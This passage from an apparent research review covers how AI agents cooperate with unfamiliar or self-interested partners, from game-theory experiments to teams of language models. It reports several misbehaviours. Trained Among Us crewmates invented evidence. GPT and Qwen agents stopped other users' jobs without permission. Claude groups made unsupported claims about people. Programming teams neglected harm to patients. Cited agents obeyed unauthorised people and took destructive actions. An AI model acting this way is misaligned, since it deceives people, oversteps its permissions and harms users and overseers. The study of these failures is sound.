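High-scoring programs often left the strangers with low returns. In one video, two players from the same entry eliminated the only stranger and then divided the territory. In another, the programs got strangers to start cleaning the river and then spent their time eating apples. Trivedi and colleagues found that hand-written programs were especially likely to pursue their own side's score at the strangers' expense. The contest was meant to reward cooperation, but its scoring rule did not count the strangers' rewards.

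The top two entries also ranked highly because of a few games and did badly in others. The organisers suggest that the final scenarios may have been too similar to those available during development. They also expect hand-written rules to do worse in games whose rules are harder to understand.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate general skill from cooperative skill. They used labels for what each scenario demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and kept seven demands that were associated with lower scores. For each entry, they then estimated seven abilities and a "base rate" of success when a demand is absent. High-scoring entries had higher base rates, while some low-scoring entries appeared better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the high-scoring entries may have gained much of their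 advantage where cooperation was unnecessary.

The base rate is weak evidence that programs could score well without cooperating with strangers, because it affects nearly every prediction in the model. If a scenario makes none of the seven demands, the predicted score is the base rate to the seventh power. If it makes one, the prediction is the relevant ability multiplied by the base rate to the sixth power, so raising the base rate from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the prediction even when cooperation is needed. A program that was simply better at everything would also have a high base rate. The videos and the winner's rules are more direct evidence.

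### When each side prefers a different way to cooperate

Some strangers want to cooperate but disagree about how. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, studies games with several cooperative equilibria, each best by a different reasonable standard. If the players follow different standards, both do badly. The draft's example is an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert. Each pair of payoffs lists player 1's reward first.

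| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Choosing Bach gives the highest total, 5 points, while choosing Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most. Alternating between them gives average rewards of 3 and 1.5, which maximizes the product of the two players' rewards, another common standard of fairness. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, mutual cooperation is best by all these standards.

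The researchers trained agents to play this game repeatedly, using two methods that achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. One was LOLA, in which agents try to influence each other's next learning update. The other was a form of tit-for-tat that learns a joint plan to maximise a chosen measure and punishes departures from the plan. The table compares pairs of agents from the same training run with pairs from different runs, averaged over 40 runs or pairings.

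| Method | Trained together | From different runs |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both maximise the total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both avoid inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | Not applicable | 0.00, 0.00 |

LOLA agents from different training runs lost half their total reward when paired, because their runs had settled on different concerts. The tit-for-tat agents lost almost none of their reward when they followed the same standard, but lost all of it when their standards differed. Each agent then kept going to the concert it preferred, even though both had learned a plan that would count as cooperative.

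A simple remedy is for each agent to announce which standards it accepts. If the lists overlap, the agents pick a shared standard at random, and otherwise each uses its preferred one. If both players accept both standards, player 1 averages 3 points and player 2 averages 1.5. But choosing whether to be flexible or to insist on one standard is a game of chicken. If player 1 insists on the highest total and player 2 stays flexible, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If player 2 insists on equality and player 1 stays flexible, each gets 2. If both insist, they get nothing.

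A strict team does not have this problem. Its members all get the same reward from every equally good plan, so no member loses reward by accepting any of them. In the landmark game, two unfamiliar teammates only need to settle on the same green landmark, while allies with different rewards also have to settle who gets the better outcome.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) describes tit-for-tat agents that are flexible without an announcement. If such an agent detects that its partner is following another acceptable standard, it chooses again from its own list of standards instead of punishing. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, ordinary tit-for-tat agents sometimes punished partners for trying to be fair. Flexibility greatly increased cooperation between separately trained agents whose lists overlapped, but these agents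 could still be exploited. The method also requires agents to know each other's rewards, which an outsider may have reason to hide.

### Learning to work with unfamiliar teammates

In ad hoc teamwork, a designer controls only some members of a team, often just one. The other members have the same reward but learned separately. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) train one agent for this setting by repeatedly generating teammates it handles badly. They measure the agent's "cooperative regret", the team's return when the teammate has its ideal partner minus the return when it has the trained agent.

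Sometimes no single choice avoids regret with every possible teammate. Suppose two agents each pick one of two objects and earn a point only if they pick different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. An agent that cannot observe its teammate beforehand has an expected regret of at least half a point with one of them. In a longer game, it can watch what the teammate does and adjust.

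A program that only searches for high regret may generate saboteurs, teammates that work well with their ideal partner but deliberately fail in situations that arise only with the trained agent. ROTATE therefore also rewards generated teammates for being competent, including in the situations the trained agent reaches. The simpler version of this rule considers only the start of the game. In that version, if the lowest possible return is zero, a weight λ on competence guarantees that the teammate and its ideal partner earn at least λ/(λ + 1) of the best possible return, or 75 per cent when λ = 3.

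ROTATE agents did better with new teammates than agents trained with earlier methods in a cooking game and a foraging game. But the training assumes that every stranger is competent and shares the agent's reward, so it does not prepare the agent for a self-interested one. Melting Pot's resident scenarios, in which several trained agents play with a minority of strangers, are closer to the situation of a team dealing with outsiders.

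### Inferring what strangers want

An agent that cannot assume other players share its goal can try to infer their goals. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called HOP, which estimates the probability of each goal another player might have and updates these estimates after every move. A player that keeps approaching a hare, for example, is probably hunting it. HOP also carries its beliefs from one episode to the next. If it gives the past a weight of 0.8, an initial belief of 90 per cent that a player hunts stags falls to 72, 58 and 46 per cent after one, two and three episodes in which the player hunts hares. To choose a move, HOP samples possible goals from these beliefs, simulates what could happen next and picks an action that does well on average.

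The main test was a stag hunt with four players, four hares and one stag. A player can catch a hare alone for 1 point. Catching the stag takes at least two players and gives 10 points to share. One agent played with three strangers of the same type for 2,400 steps, and the table shows its scores over the last 600. A score of 1 equals a benchmark of very good play, and 0 is the lowest result among the methods compared.

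| Three strangers | HOP | Self-interested A3C | Prosocial A3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hunt stags | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Always hunt hares | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Act at random | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Learn with LOLA | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Self-interested A3C did best with hare hunters because it had already learned to hunt hares, which is the best reply to them, but this made it do badly with stag hunters. Prosocial A3C did badly with hare hunters because it kept trying to hunt stags with partners who did not help. HOP did reasonably well with both, but it began by predicting that others would hunt stags, as its partners had in training, and reached only half the benchmark with hare hunters.

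Huang and colleagues also tested a game in which removing a snowdrift gives all four players 6 points but takes 4 points in total from those who remove it. An agent that clears all six drifts alone earns 12 points, while each free-rider earns 36. Because 12 points is still better than nothing, an agent that recognises free-riders should clear the snow in its own interest. HOP scored 0.55 with three players who never cleared snow, compared with 0.38 for prosocial A3C and 0.14 for self-interested A3C. HOP's designer has to list the possible goals in advance, and HOP may struggle with a stranger whose goal is not on the list.

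*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents MRDG, a method that stores examples of how teammates and opponents behaved. During play, MRDG retrieves examples in which teammates did well or opponents did badly, and a second network uses them to adjust the agent's policy. MRDG outperformed earlier methods with unfamiliar players in StarCraft, a cooking game and Melting Pot. Its division of players into teammates and opponents fits games with clear sides better than mixed-motive games, where the same player can be both.

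### Training against varied partners

Exposure to varied unfamiliar partners can also change how agents treat each other. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents were sequence models, which choose each move from the whole history of the game and so can adapt to a partner without changing their parameters. An agent played another learning agent in half the games and a partner that followed a simple random rule in the other half. The rule set the partner's probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Agents did not know which kind of partner they had.

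Learning agents came to cooperate with each other, although each maximised only its own reward, both with a standard actor-critic method and with a new method that predicts how the game will continue. The researchers then removed parts of the set-up. Agents ended up defecting when they trained only with another learning agent, and also when they trained with varied partners but knew from the start who each one was.

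Weis and colleagues explain the result in stages, which they tested separately over ten runs:

1. An agent trained against random rules learned to work out its partner's rule during a game and play the best reply.
2. The researchers froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, meaning that it made cooperation the other's best reply while keeping a larger share of the reward for itself.
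3. When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and they moved towards mutual cooperation.

The second removal test suggests that uncertainty about the partner matters because an agent that knows it faces another learner can keep a separate policy for that case and defect. Without this knowledge, the agent has to respond to what its partner does, so the partner can influence it.

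But the cooperating agents had trained in the same set-up, so the main result does not show that they would cooperate with learners trained in a different one. The prisoner's dilemma also has an obvious cooperative outcome, whereas in Bach or Stravinsky, two agents that each push for their preferred concert might end up at different ones.

### Which strangers are missing

These tests have found weaknesses that do not appear when agents play with partners they trained with, but the results depend on which strangers the designers chose. Melting Pot's bots include free-riders, unconditional cooperators and players that retaliate after one or two defections. These bots react to events, but their training ended before the test, so unlike Blumenkamp and Prorok's outsider, they do not learn a team's habits over many games. HOP was tested with strangers that could keep learning, but none of them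 modelled human behaviour.

Few of the reported results separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of self-interest. A team that does badly with a selfish stranger might do just as badly with an unfamiliar partner that shares its reward. The contest's practice scenarios included some of the necessary comparisons. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, the same majority could be joined by a visitor that always cooperated or by visitors that always defected. But the ranking averaged over scenarios, which hides such differences. A clearer test would pair the same team with a familiar partner, an unfamiliar partner that shares the team's reward, and an unfamiliar partner that has a separate reward.

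Players in the contest could also communicate only through their visible actions, so strangers could not make promises or lie in words. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes the contest's successor, which tested language-model agents with varied partners in a simulation that runs in ordinary language.

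## Teams of people and language models with private or hidden aims

In a hidden-role game, such as Werewolf (also called Mafia) or *The Resistance: Avalon*, a team has to work together before its members know who their teammates are. A majority of loyal players shares one goal, and a minority works against it. The minority knows which side everyone is on, but most loyal players know only their own role. The game is zero-sum, so the minority are opponents of the loyal players rather than merely self-interested.

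In five-player Avalon, three loyal players face two spies. In each round, a leader proposes who should go on a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal. The players on the mission then secretly choose whether to support or sabotage it, and it fails if anyone sabotages it. The spies win if three missions fail. One loyal player, Merlin, knows who the spies are. If three missions succeed, the spies can still win by guessing who Merlin is, so Merlin has to guide the others without being too obvious.

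### What a team can achieve without knowing its members

Teammates in other games can agree on a secret plan before play, but in hidden-role games the spies would hear it too. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a hidden-role equilibrium as the loyal players' best joint strategy against a minority of spies who know that strategy and make the best reply to it. If the spies instead had to fix their strategy first, the loyal players could choose a long random password, announce it at the start and recognise one another at once.

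How well the loyal side can do depends on whether players can send private messages. In a five-player version of the matching game, one player, chosen at random, is secretly the opponent. The loyal players win only if all five players pick the same number, 0 or 1. If everyone knew who the opponent was, loyal players with a shared secret coin would win half the time. With hidden roles and only public messages, they win 1/16 of the time, the same as if each player tossed a coin without talking. With private messages, they win 1/6 of the time.

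The strategy that achieves 1/6 uses a mediator, a trusted go-between who privately tells each player which number to pick. The mediator chooses at random among 12 sets of instructions. In two of them all five numbers match, and in the other ten exactly one player's number differs. If the opponent receives a 0, six cases are equally likely:

- Everyone received a 0, so the opponent should pick 1 to spoil the match.
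- Everyone else received a 1, so the opponent should pick 0.
- One of the other four players received a 1 and the rest received a 0, which covers four cases. The loyal players then fail whatever the opponent does.

The opponent cannot tell the first two cases apart, so it guesses wrong in one of them, and the loyal side wins one case in six.

If more than half of the players are loyal, they can replace the mediator by using cryptographic protocols to do its calculations together, without revealing anyone's private information. Carminati and colleagues prove that the best strategy can then be computed in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed and the minority acts as one player. If the players can send only public messages, the problem is NP-hard.

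Carminati and colleagues used this method to calculate the loyal side's exact chance of winning several versions of Avalon.

| Version | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| No Merlin | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Merlin knows both spies | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Merlin knows one spy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Merlin knows neither spy | 0.28 | 0.29 |

In the version without Merlin, the loyal side could always win if everyone knew the roles. Hiding the roles reduces its chance of winning from 1 to 0.30 with five players. An informed Merlin removes this reduction. The spies can always guess at random which of the three loyal players is Merlin, so the loyal side can win at most two thirds of the time, and it reaches that limit.

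A Merlin who knows neither spy still helps the loyal side, which wins 0.28 of the time. If this Merlin were useless, it would win 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.20 of the time. Merlin's card helps because it differs from the other loyal cards. In a smaller game that shows why, two loyal players and one spy elect a winner by majority vote, and the winner's side gets the point. If the loyal cards look the same, the spy can pretend to hold one, and the loyal side wins at most two thirds of the time. If one loyal card has an A on it and the other a B, everyone announces a letter. Whichever letter the spy claims, two players now claim it, so the loyal players elect the one who announced the other letter and always win.

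The loss a team suffers because its members are hidden is limited, since at worst the team can guess who its members are and play as if the guess were right. Five players with two spies have ten possible pairs of spies, so hidden roles can cut the team's chance of winning by a factor of at most ten. The loss from acting without a shared signal has no such limit.

### DeepRole's games with people

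*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepRole, a program for playing five-player Avalon. It starts by treating 60 role assignments as equally likely, then updates their probabilities.

First, DeepRole rules out role assignments that contradict what has happened. If a two-player mission fails, at least one of the two must be a spy, which eliminates 18 of the 60 assignments. From this alone, an observer would raise the probability that each of those players is a spy from 2/5 to 4/7. Second, DeepRole gives more weight to assignments under which the players' votes and proposals would have been likely.

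DeepRole chooses its moves using counterfactual regret minimisation, which simulates play repeatedly and gives more probability to actions that would have done better. This method provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but that guarantee does not extend to Avalon. Neural networks estimate each side's chances in later rounds, so the program does not have to simulate the whole game. DeepRole learned only from games against itself.

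In an earlier experiment, people played the prey against trained hunters, but DeepRole played with people as well as against them, on a public Avalon website. The table gives the win rate of the fifth player's side, with standard errors.

| Fifth player's role | With four DeepRole players: DeepRole | With four DeepRole players: person | With four people: DeepRole | With four people: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
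| Either | 46.9 ± 0.6% | 38.8 ± 1.3% | 60.0 ± 5.5% | 48.1 ± 1.2% |
| Loyal | 34.4 ± 0.7% | 25.6 ± 1.5% | 51.4 ± 8.2% | 40.3 ± 1.5% |
| Spy | 65.6 ± 0.9% | 57.8 ± 2.0% | 67.4 ± 7.1% | 59.7 ± 1.9% |

DeepRole was clearly the better partner for copies of itself. Serrino and colleagues also conclude that it was a better partner for people, but the evidence is weaker. DeepRole played only 80 games with four people, and it was a spy in 43 of them, or 54 per cent. People in all-human games were spies 40 per cent of the time, and spies win more often. If DeepRole had been a spy as often as they were, its overall win rate would have been about 58 per cent. Its advantage would then be about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 6.

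DeepRole neither sent nor read chat messages, so it did not have to persuade anyone or detect lies in conversation. The people also knew which players were programs. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) describes a system that adds conversation, using a language model to interpret what players say and a separate probability model to track who is likely to be a spy.

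### Training language models to find hidden opponents

Language models can play these games in ordinary language, but a win or loss gives them little information about which remarks helped. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of Among Us, in which four crewmates try to complete tasks and identify one imposter, who is trying to kill them.

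The method adds two training signals. It teaches crewmates to listen by training each one to predict the imposter after every message. It teaches them to speak by rewarding a crewmate when its message raises the probability that the living crewmates assign to the true imposter. If three crewmates assigned probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the true imposter before a message and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 afterwards, the speaker's reward would be 0.5, the sum of the increases.

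Crewmates trained with both signals won about twice as often as those trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of the improvement came from listening. They still won 51 to 56 per cent of games against imposters trained to mislead them.

When all the crewmates learned together, some groups won by staying silent, waiting for the imposter to speak and voting it out. This convention works like the password in Carminati and colleagues' argument, because it exposes a player who does not know it. Groups using it won nearly every game at first, but it would fail against an imposter that also stayed silent. Sarkar and colleagues prevented the convention by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed during training, so the others could not rely on everyone adopting the same habit.

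The trained crewmates also invented evidence to get the right player ejected. Their reward for speaking depended on whether others became more confident in the correct answer, not on whether the message was true.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also found that rewarding only the final result worked poorly. In Werewolf, the trained player's success rate reached 88 per cent during training but ended at about 38 per cent. They then rewarded players for identifying roles and for moving the group's votes in a useful direction. In nine-player Werewolf, this raised the villagers' win rate from about 10 per cent to at least 95 per cent.

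The trained villagers won between 72 and 96 per cent of games against nine models playing the werewolves. But the same trained model controlled every villager, so the test included no unfamiliar teammates. The silent crewmates had also won nearly every game with partners that shared their convention. A test with one or two unfamiliar villagers would show whether the trained players can cooperate more generally.

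An earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which changed only the instructions, suggests that players need to know whom to suspect before they try to persuade anyone. Without extra instructions, the small model Qwen3-4B won 21 per cent of Werewolf games as the villagers. Telling it to plan how to influence others reduced this to 12 per cent, while telling it to keep track of likely roles raised it to 30 per cent. With both instructions, it won 34 per cent.

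Reading a discussion and winning a game are separate skills. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) tested models' judgments on 51 recorded Werewolf matches. Human villagers had voted for a werewolf 76.7 per cent of the time, and the paper's largest trained model had the highest voting accuracy of those compared. The models' judgments could not affect the matches, so the test does not show whether they could convince others.

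The loyal side is usually harder to play. Against GPT-5.4, one trained agent won 26.9 per cent of its Avalon games on the loyal side and 63.6 per cent as a spy, according to *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026). The margins of error were more than 10 percentage points, but DeepRole and the human players showed the same pattern. Loyal players have to work out who their teammates are, which spies know from the start.

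### Household tasks with private goals

Teammates can also have private goals without being opponents. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a simulated house, usually with three agents. Each agent can enter only some rooms, knows things the others do not and can send only a few messages. In one task, an agent opens a fridge but never tells the teammates who need to know.

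In half the tasks, agents have only a shared goal. In the rest, each agent also has a private goal, such as leaving an object in a particular state. The private goals do not directly conflict with the shared one, but agents must divide their turns and messages between them. Before accepting a task, the researchers checked that agents could complete it when they all had full information. Failures in the test therefore come mainly from how agents handle information, not from an inability to move around the house.

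Seven models attempted 40 tasks at each of two difficulty levels, standard and hard, with three attempts per task. No model completed any hard task on all three attempts. Across the seven models, agents succeeded in about 5 per cent of attempts at hard tasks, both with and without private goals. On standard tasks, they succeeded in about 15 per cent of attempts with private goals and 22 per cent without.

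On hard tasks, Kimi-K2.5 succeeded more often with private goals (9.3 per cent) than without them (3.0 per cent), but these rates come from only 5 successes in 54 attempts and 2 in 66. Some of Kimi's runs were also incomplete, and missing attempts counted as failures. Three other models did slightly better on hard tasks with private goals, and the remaining three did worse. On standard tasks, six of the seven models scored lower with private goals.

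Juneja and colleagues suggest that a private goal may sometimes help by giving an agent a clearer plan. They did not test this directly, because the tasks with private goals were different from those without. A direct test would add a private goal to a task and leave everything else the same.

The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of what each agent knew. In 7 cases, an agent shared a crucial fact too late. In 8, an agent completed an action but did not make sure the right teammate knew. In 4, an agent wasted scarce messages. Some agents with private goals also damaged the shared plan to pursue their own goal, while others announced that goal so early that their partners could block it.

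Knowing what a teammate believes was not enough to prevent these mistakes. On hard tasks, Gemini-Pro correctly answered 63.3 per cent of direct questions about other agents' knowledge but completed the task in only 6.7 per cent of attempts.

### One agent per user

In practice, agents' private goals may come from the people they represent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user, called the coordinator, with groups in which each user had a separate agent. The agents in these groups had no built-in common goal, so the groups were not teams in the strict sense, but the study measured how well each group did as a whole.

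They used 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Researchers share a limited computing budget overnight. In one scenario, four users want jobs that need 288 million tokens, the units of text a model produces, but the budget is 100 million.
- Programmers need to merge their changes before a deadline but share the machines that test them.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to move other patients to make room.
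- Friends share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a specific request.

The table gives the main results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. The first two rows show the share of the best possible value, and the last row shows how often the clinic booked the urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the displaced patient.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents after the best remedy |
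|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Better than one agent for groups of four or eight |
| Merging changes | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | 95%, 92% |

Messaging helped a great deal with the computing budget, where separate agents that could not communicate reached only 7 and 2 per cent. It was less useful at the clinic, where agents could already leave notes on patients' records, and Opus 5 agents scored 11.5 points higher without it.

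In the computing-budget task, many agents did nothing. As groups grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent, although the larger groups also faced different scenarios. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per episode. Groups usually scored higher in episodes where this happened, so a higher total score doesn't rule out harm to individual users.

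Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results for every group size. Unlike the others, the leader was instructed to maximise the value of everyone's work. Programmers' agents did not need a leader once they had the release manager's priorities, though Sonnet 5 agents also needed instructions to drop the least important change.

At the clinic, agents often had the necessary information but did not use it. When facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent in the group knew everything relevant about 80 per cent of the patients whom Opus 5 agents failed to help. The agents tended to offer a later appointment instead of moving a routine patient. The most successful remedy was to instruct them to find a same-day slot, act on information from relatives and finish booking before ending the call. The coordinator's figures come from runs without these instructions, so they do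 not show that separate agents do better than a coordinator when both have the same guidance.

In the shared orders, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as separate agents did. The person's agent nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but the request was in that agent's context (the text the model could take into account) in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases when the order went through. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes, 46 per cent succeeded with no change. Letting only a leader check out barely helped, with 47 per cent succeeding, but blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73 per cent.

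The comparison with a coordinator does not isolate the effect of private aims, because the coordinator also starts with more information. It receives every user's request and can weigh them together, while each separate agent starts with one request and works for one person. To isolate the effect, Paliskara and colleagues would also need to test separate agents that start with one request each but all try to help the whole group.

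### When nobody takes responsibility

Teams of language models can behave differently from a single agent even when no member has a private aim. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All nine team members used the same Claude model and worked towards the same goals.

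One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it cannot do both. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program would have to treat at least 27 to meet the first target. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so the lowest possible average would be $1,445.

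The program's choice therefore shows how its makers weighed safety against cost. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. A model's results on this task did not reliably predict its results on a second one, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

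The team's program scored lower on safety but also saved money, so the lower score alone does not establish miscoordination. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because it comes from one decision-maker who sees the whole problem. The agents' records suggest that teams did not deliberately trade safety for savings. Team members tested the finished program less often than the single agent did, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it.

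The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety in the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points after the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. However, the language model that labelled these behaviours had access to each program's final score, which could have influenced its labels. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

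The gap between teams and single agents often remained when agents reviewed each other's work, joined a group chat or were told that everyone was responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document for the whole team with one programmer who had authority to change any part of the program. It brought teams back to the level of single agents for every model in the sepsis task, but left a gap of 8 points for one model in the news task. Either measure alone was less reliable.

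The two parts seem to work differently. A safety leader increased testing and repairs, while the document made agents more cautious without changing how often they tested. In another experiment with consulting proposals, an independent ethics leader also improved the work of teams using Claude Opus 4.1.

### Reports from outside the experiments

These results come from simulations, and neither *Worse Together* nor *Aligning AI Teams* surveys systems in everyday use, but both cite incidents from less controlled settings. Paliskara and colleagues mention a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and a group of agents that took over a public wiki. They note that the agents misbehaved despite having a shared goal. Srinivasan and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study that tested agents for several weeks in a live laboratory. The study recorded agents obeying people who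 had no authority over them and taking destructive actions.

Such incidents show that groups of agents can cause harm outside a game, but not how often this happens or whether a single agent would have done better. To answer those questions, researchers would need records of ordinary successes as well as failures, and would need to give similar tasks to single agents.

### How these failures differ from those of trained players

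Some of these failures resemble those in the reinforcement-learning experiments but have different causes. A trained chaser may leave the work to its partner because it learns from a shared reward. The idle agents with the computing budget and the programmers who ignored safety problems seem to have treated the problem as someone else's job, and they were not learning from the group's score during the tests. This may be why a new instruction or a change to the software could improve their results without further training.

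Teammates that train together also develop shared habits, which help them until they are paired with an unfamiliar partner. Language models that start a task without such habits may all make the same choice when they need to spread out. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that shared capacity for eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.0 to 7.25 for a model called Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Gemini. When every agent in a group received the same number, the averages were 5.1 for Sol and 5.5 for Gemini. The different numbers gave agents a way to divide the work, much as a fixed convention sends two teammates to different landmarks. They did not help Haiku agents, which all made the same choice in every condition.

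Agents can also make false statements when their interests don't conflict. Blumenkamp and Prorok's outsider learned to send misleading messages because they increased its reward. But the crewmates in Among Us made up evidence to persuade their own teammates of something true. In the shared orders, another language model judged that agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude groups' episodes, although nothing in the task rewarded this.
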